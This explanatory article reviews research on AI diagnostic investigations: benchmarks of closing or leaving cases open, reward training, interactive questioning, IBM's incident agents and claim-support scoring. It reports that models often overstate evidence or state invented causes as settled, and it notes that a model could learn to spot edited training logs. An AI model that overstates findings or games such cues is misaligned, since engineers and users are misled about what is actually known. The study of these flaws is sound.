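The researchers assembled 731 cases, of which 412 came from reports on transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects, and 319 were server incidents at a large internet company. In each case, a model starts with a short description, a few pieces of evidence and an index of everything else in the file, typically about a hundred items under neutral titles. It can request up to 12 items per turn for 15 turns. After each turn, it writes which hypotheses the new evidence supports or weakens and what to check next.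 At the end, it either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and describes what is missing.

In one file, a small plane twice failed to climb, then reached about 20 feet on a third take-off and hit trees. A later test found low compression in one cylinder, but the test was unsupervised and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. An untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, reported a serious engine defect and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but still closed the case.

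Bi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the official analysis and outcome and had it write example investigations. A program rejected examples that cited evidence before requesting it or contradicted the official result. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on 545 examples, then trained it further with a reward of 1 for each correct "close" or "leave open" decision and −1 for each incorrect one, with small deductions for faults such as missing citations.

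The main test used 64 cases from the official reports, of which 23 had a determined cause and 41 did not.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, after reward training | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed the cases that should close | 81.2% | 44.9% | 81.2% | 100% |
| Left undetermined cases open | 18.7% | 93.5% | 85.4% | 58.5% |
| Named the right cause | 54% | 56% | 62% | 84% |
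| Overstated the evidence | 97% | 35% | 38% | 91% |
| Right cause, not overstated | 3% | 43% | 36% | 9% |

Fine-tuning greatly changed how the model presented its findings but had little effect on how often it found the cause. Gemini was much better at finding causes but overstated the evidence nearly every time, so being good at diagnosis evidently doesn't make a model careful about what it claims.

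The drawback of fine-tuning was that the model left more than half of the solvable cases open. Only 32% of its answers that left a case open identified the specific missing evidence. The rest offered little more than a general statement that the evidence was insufficient, which an engineer cannot act on. Gemini left fewer cases open and was much better at identifying the missing evidence.

The reward training recovered the lost closures, but it made the model less likely to discuss other explanations, which it did in 17% of its answers instead of 38%. Its decisions also followed the evidence less closely. To measure this, the researchers removed the items that supported a conclusion and compared the result with removing the same number of other items. The fine-tuned model closed 26 percentage points fewer cases when the supporting evidence was gone, and the difference fell to 16 points after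 the reward training. For the untrained model and Gemini, it was only 6 and 7 points. This test used just 23 cases, but a set of 62 that included server incidents gave the same ranking.

The removal test is important because the headline accuracy could be misleading. Most aviation and vehicle-defect cases in the collection end undetermined, while most of the other reports end with a cause. A rule based only on a case's source would average 83.0% across the two kinds of decision, about the same as the best Qwen model's 83.3%. Within each type of report, where that rule scores 50%, the model averaged 74.1%, so it had learned more than this shortcut. On cases from new fields, however, no model was clearly better than chance within any one field.

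The researchers also tried two variants that failed. When they removed the examples that ended without a cause, the fine-tuned model never left a case open. When they added a second model's scores for the quality of the conclusions to the reward, the model in training closed fewer and fewer cases, and soon closed only 17.4% of those it should have. They suspect that the scores ranked one wrong answer above another even when every attempt was wrong, which made the model less likely to close any case.

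GPT-6 Sol was both the teacher and the main judge of overstatement, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers more leniently, finding overstatement in 81% of the untrained model's answers, 11% of the fine-tuned model's and 55% of Gemini's. The improvement from training is therefore fairly secure, but the exact rates depend on the judge.

Prompting the untrained model to keep the same running record of hypotheses did not produce this restraint; the model still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers.

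### Keeping rival causes open

Most assistants will never receive such specialised training, but developers can build some of the same behaviour into the software that runs a model. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of possible causes and asks the user questions before choosing one.

The running example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start. The pressure switch may be faulty, or the capacitor that helps the motor start may have worn out. The system asks whether the motor hums or is silent during a failed start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which makes a faulty switch less likely but doesn't prove that the capacitor has worn out. When two parts of the system point to different causes, the next question must help distinguish between those causes. When they agree, the system looks for another possible cause that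 it has not yet tested.

The system gives each possible cause a weight. After an informative answer, it multiplies each weight by a factor that reflects how well the cause fits the answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the user doesn't know the answer, the weights stay the same, which guards against treating missing evidence as a sign that nothing happened.

The system limits the largest factor to twice the smallest. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that a dropped connection stopped the upload, 30% for an oversized file and 20% for an expired login. The user then reports that the progress bar never moved, which rules out a dropped connection. The connection would still fall only to 33%, while the file rose to 40% and the login to 27%. The limit reduces the harm from one misleading answer, but it also weakens the effect of a decisive one. Marozzo and Liò describe the weights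 as rough guides, and removing the updates lowered the system's score by less than a point.

The test used 100 solved problems from technical forums and a simulated user who knew only what the original poster had revealed before the solution. A diagnosis scored 100 if it matched both the faulty part and the way it had failed. The system averaged 79.2, compared with 67.3 for answering immediately and 72.8 for a model that reasoned and asked questions without the extra structure. A simple version that always asked five questions scored 72.3, although the full system asked only slightly more. The margins of error overlap, so the system's advantage over other questioning methods is less certain than its advantage over answering immediately.

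Every method in the test had to name exactly one cause, and an answer that named two scored zero. The results therefore can't show whether the system would report that the cause was unknown, and its design makes it choose one even when it has run out of questions. The best cause on its shortlist averaged 89.2, ten points above the one it chose, so a user might learn more from the shortlist than from the single cause it chose.

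In the main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the investigator, the simulated user and the grader. If Gemini is wrong about how pumps fail, it could answer its own question incorrectly and then grade the resulting diagnosis as correct. The system still outperformed the less structured questioner when GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 was the investigator. This is only partly reassuring, because Gemini still played the user and graded the diagnoses.

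Ten technically trained people also tried the system on problems of their own. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.5 for trust and 3.0 for time efficiency, compared with 2.9 and 4.8 for an assistant that answered immediately. But the system names a single cause whether or not the evidence supports it, so people may also trust it more when it is wrong.

Asking the user works only if the user has the missing observation. In computer systems, that observation is often in a log the agent never opened. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) traced failed diagnoses in simulated IT incidents and found that agents had usually not fetched the deciding evidence and had seldom ignored evidence already in their context.

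Their system, built at IBM, leaves less of the search to the model. Ordinary software keeps a map of how the components depend on one another and chooses which to examine next. The model looks at one component at a time and labels it as the origin of the fault, a symptom, healthy, or "defer" (the evidence is inconclusive). If new evidence changes a label, the software has the model re-examine the neighbouring components. If a label keeps changing, the software sets it to "defer".

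The researchers illustrate the benefit with a flash sale in which extra traffic passes through a chain of services until the database at the end runs out of memory. An agent that stops at the memory error will blame the database, and an engineer who restarts the database will soon see the same failure. Jha and colleagues report an average sevenfold improvement over agents that planned their own search, on a measure that rewards getting the diagnosis right in most repeated runs. IBM's software can add newly discovered components and revisit old ones, whereas the weakest of the published agents discussed earlier followed steps fixed in advance. This difference may reconcile the result with the earlier finding that simple set-ups beat published agents with fixed procedures.

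### Labelling each claim with its support

A model's report on an investigation can state observations and guesses in the same tone. For example, "The processor was above 95% at 3 p.m." may come from a measurement, while the next sentence, "this caused the slowdown", may be the model's inference. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) proposes labelling every claim with its kind of support, such as a tool result, an inference or general knowledge. A second model then classifies each claim as supported, unsupported, contradicted or complementary (a different view that doesn't conflict with the rest). Kamelhar works for Oracle and ran the tests on Oracle's software.

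The method combines the labels into one score:

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

G, U, X and K are the total weights of the supported, unsupported, contradicted and complementary claims. A tool result weighs more than an inference. ρ, which Kamelhar set to 0.5, controls how much contradictions count. A report that scores at least 0.80 goes to the user. If the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, the model rewrites the summary, which takes little compute. Below 0.65, the agents investigate again.

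The labels are more useful than the score because the score is an average, which can hide a problem with the one claim the user cares about. For example, a report on why an upload failed might contain two facts from the log, each with a weight of 1, and one unsupported inference about the cause, with a weight of 0.6. It scores 2 / 2.6, or 0.77, and the model has to rewrite it. With two more true but irrelevant facts from the log, the report would score 0.87 and reach the user with the invented cause still in it. The original report would also score 0.87 if the log contradicted the cause instead of merely failing to support it, because ρ halves the weight of a contradiction.

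Kamelhar tested the method on FEVER, a collection of short claims to check against Wikipedia, not on real incidents. With GPT-5.4 as the checker, the method identified 24% of false claims as contradicted. A simpler method using the same model identified 63%, and a classifier trained on FEVER identified all of them. Kamelhar argues that this comparison favours methods with only two categories, since the new method can also label a false claim "unsupported".

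In another test, Kamelhar had a model write reports with deliberate overstatements, scored 50 of them with GPT-5.4 as the checker, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the same reports. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about −0.25, so reports that one model rated more highly tended to do slightly worse with the other. With such a small sample, the true correlation could be zero, but a useful score should have shown a clearly positive one. Kamelhar attributes part of the disagreement to GPT-5.4 giving reports credit for saying that the evidence didn't mention something, even when they also contained fabrications.

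A model that checks another model's explanation can approve an invented cause because it also rates that cause as plausible. Using a checker from another company may help, but both models may have learned from similar text that slow servers mean heavy traffic. A program that tests whether a cited log line exists doesn't have this weakness, but it can't judge whether the line supports the conclusion.

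### Logs, documents and "no fault found"

Giving a model more to read is the only remedy that can turn an unobserved cause into an observed one, which is why Replit gave its agent the full product documentation. But access doesn't automatically reduce invention. In the *TruthRL* experiments, retrieved documents raised the untrained Llama model's share of right answers on CRAG from 40.1% to 48.8%, mostly on questions it had previously declined, while its share of wrong answers fell only from 44.5% to 43.5%. Averaged over four sets of questions, wrong answers rose slightly. Training with the three-level reward but no documents cut wrong answers on CRAG to 16.3%, though right answers slipped to 38.7%. With both, the model got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong.

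The records also need to show when nothing is wrong, because an empty search result is ambiguous, as the earlier diagnosis tests showed. Dalal and colleagues sell software that can return an explicit finding that there is no active root cause. They credit this feature for the drop in invented incidents in their small test.

The same study covered a real fault, in which a payment service rejected every transaction. With access to the software, three of the four agents went from five correct answers out of six to all six, while the fourth already had all six without it. One extra answer for each of three agents, in a vendor's test of a single fault, is weak evidence of better accuracy. The improvement in speed was larger, with the average time to a diagnosis falling by 63%.

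An explicit all-clear can also create a false belief. The vendor's software recognises faults by comparing symptoms with a library of known failures, so a new kind of fault could produce "no root cause" when there is one. A safer result would list what the software checked and for which period. "No errors in the checkout log between 2:50 and 3:10" supports a narrower conclusion than "no root cause", and lets an engineer see at once if the search covered the wrong period.

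### The failed upload with these measures in place

The best-supported ways to keep a model from inventing an answer to "Why did my upload fail at 3 p.m.?" are to retrieve the evidence that identifies the cause and to train the model on cases where that evidence is missing. A developer could create the training cases by making thousands of test uploads fail in known ways, then removing the lines that identify the cause from half of the logs, as in the log test proposed earlier.

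With the complete log, the model would receive a reward of 1 for naming the right cause and −1 for naming a wrong one or leaving the question open. With the edited log, it would receive 1 for leaving the question open and −1 for stating any cause as settled, even the true one. Averaged equally over both kinds of log, a model that always left the question open would score 0, and so would one that always named a cause and got every complete log right. Only a model that checked whether the log contained the necessary evidence could average close to 1.

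Vague answers were the main weakness of Bi and colleagues' fine-tuned model, so the developer could give the point for an open answer only if it asks for the missing item. The developer knows which item was removed, so an ordinary program could check the request without another model's judgment. Nobody has tested this exact scheme. A model might learn to spot edited logs from accidental traces of the editing, so the developer would also need to remove unrelated lines from the complete logs.

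In the live product, the log search should report its time range and whether it found the upload. If it finds the start of the upload but no record of how it ended, the assistant could reply, "The log shows that your upload started at 3:00, but not why it stopped. Uploads most often stop because of a dropped connection, but an oversized file or an expired login can also be the cause. Did the page show an error code?"

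The reply separates information in the log from general knowledge, keeps the useful guess, and asks for the observation most likely to identify the cause. If the user answers "413", the assistant can name the file size as the cause. If there was no code, it could ask where the progress bar stopped. Each question takes the user's time, though, and someone with a small file may reasonably prefer to try again.
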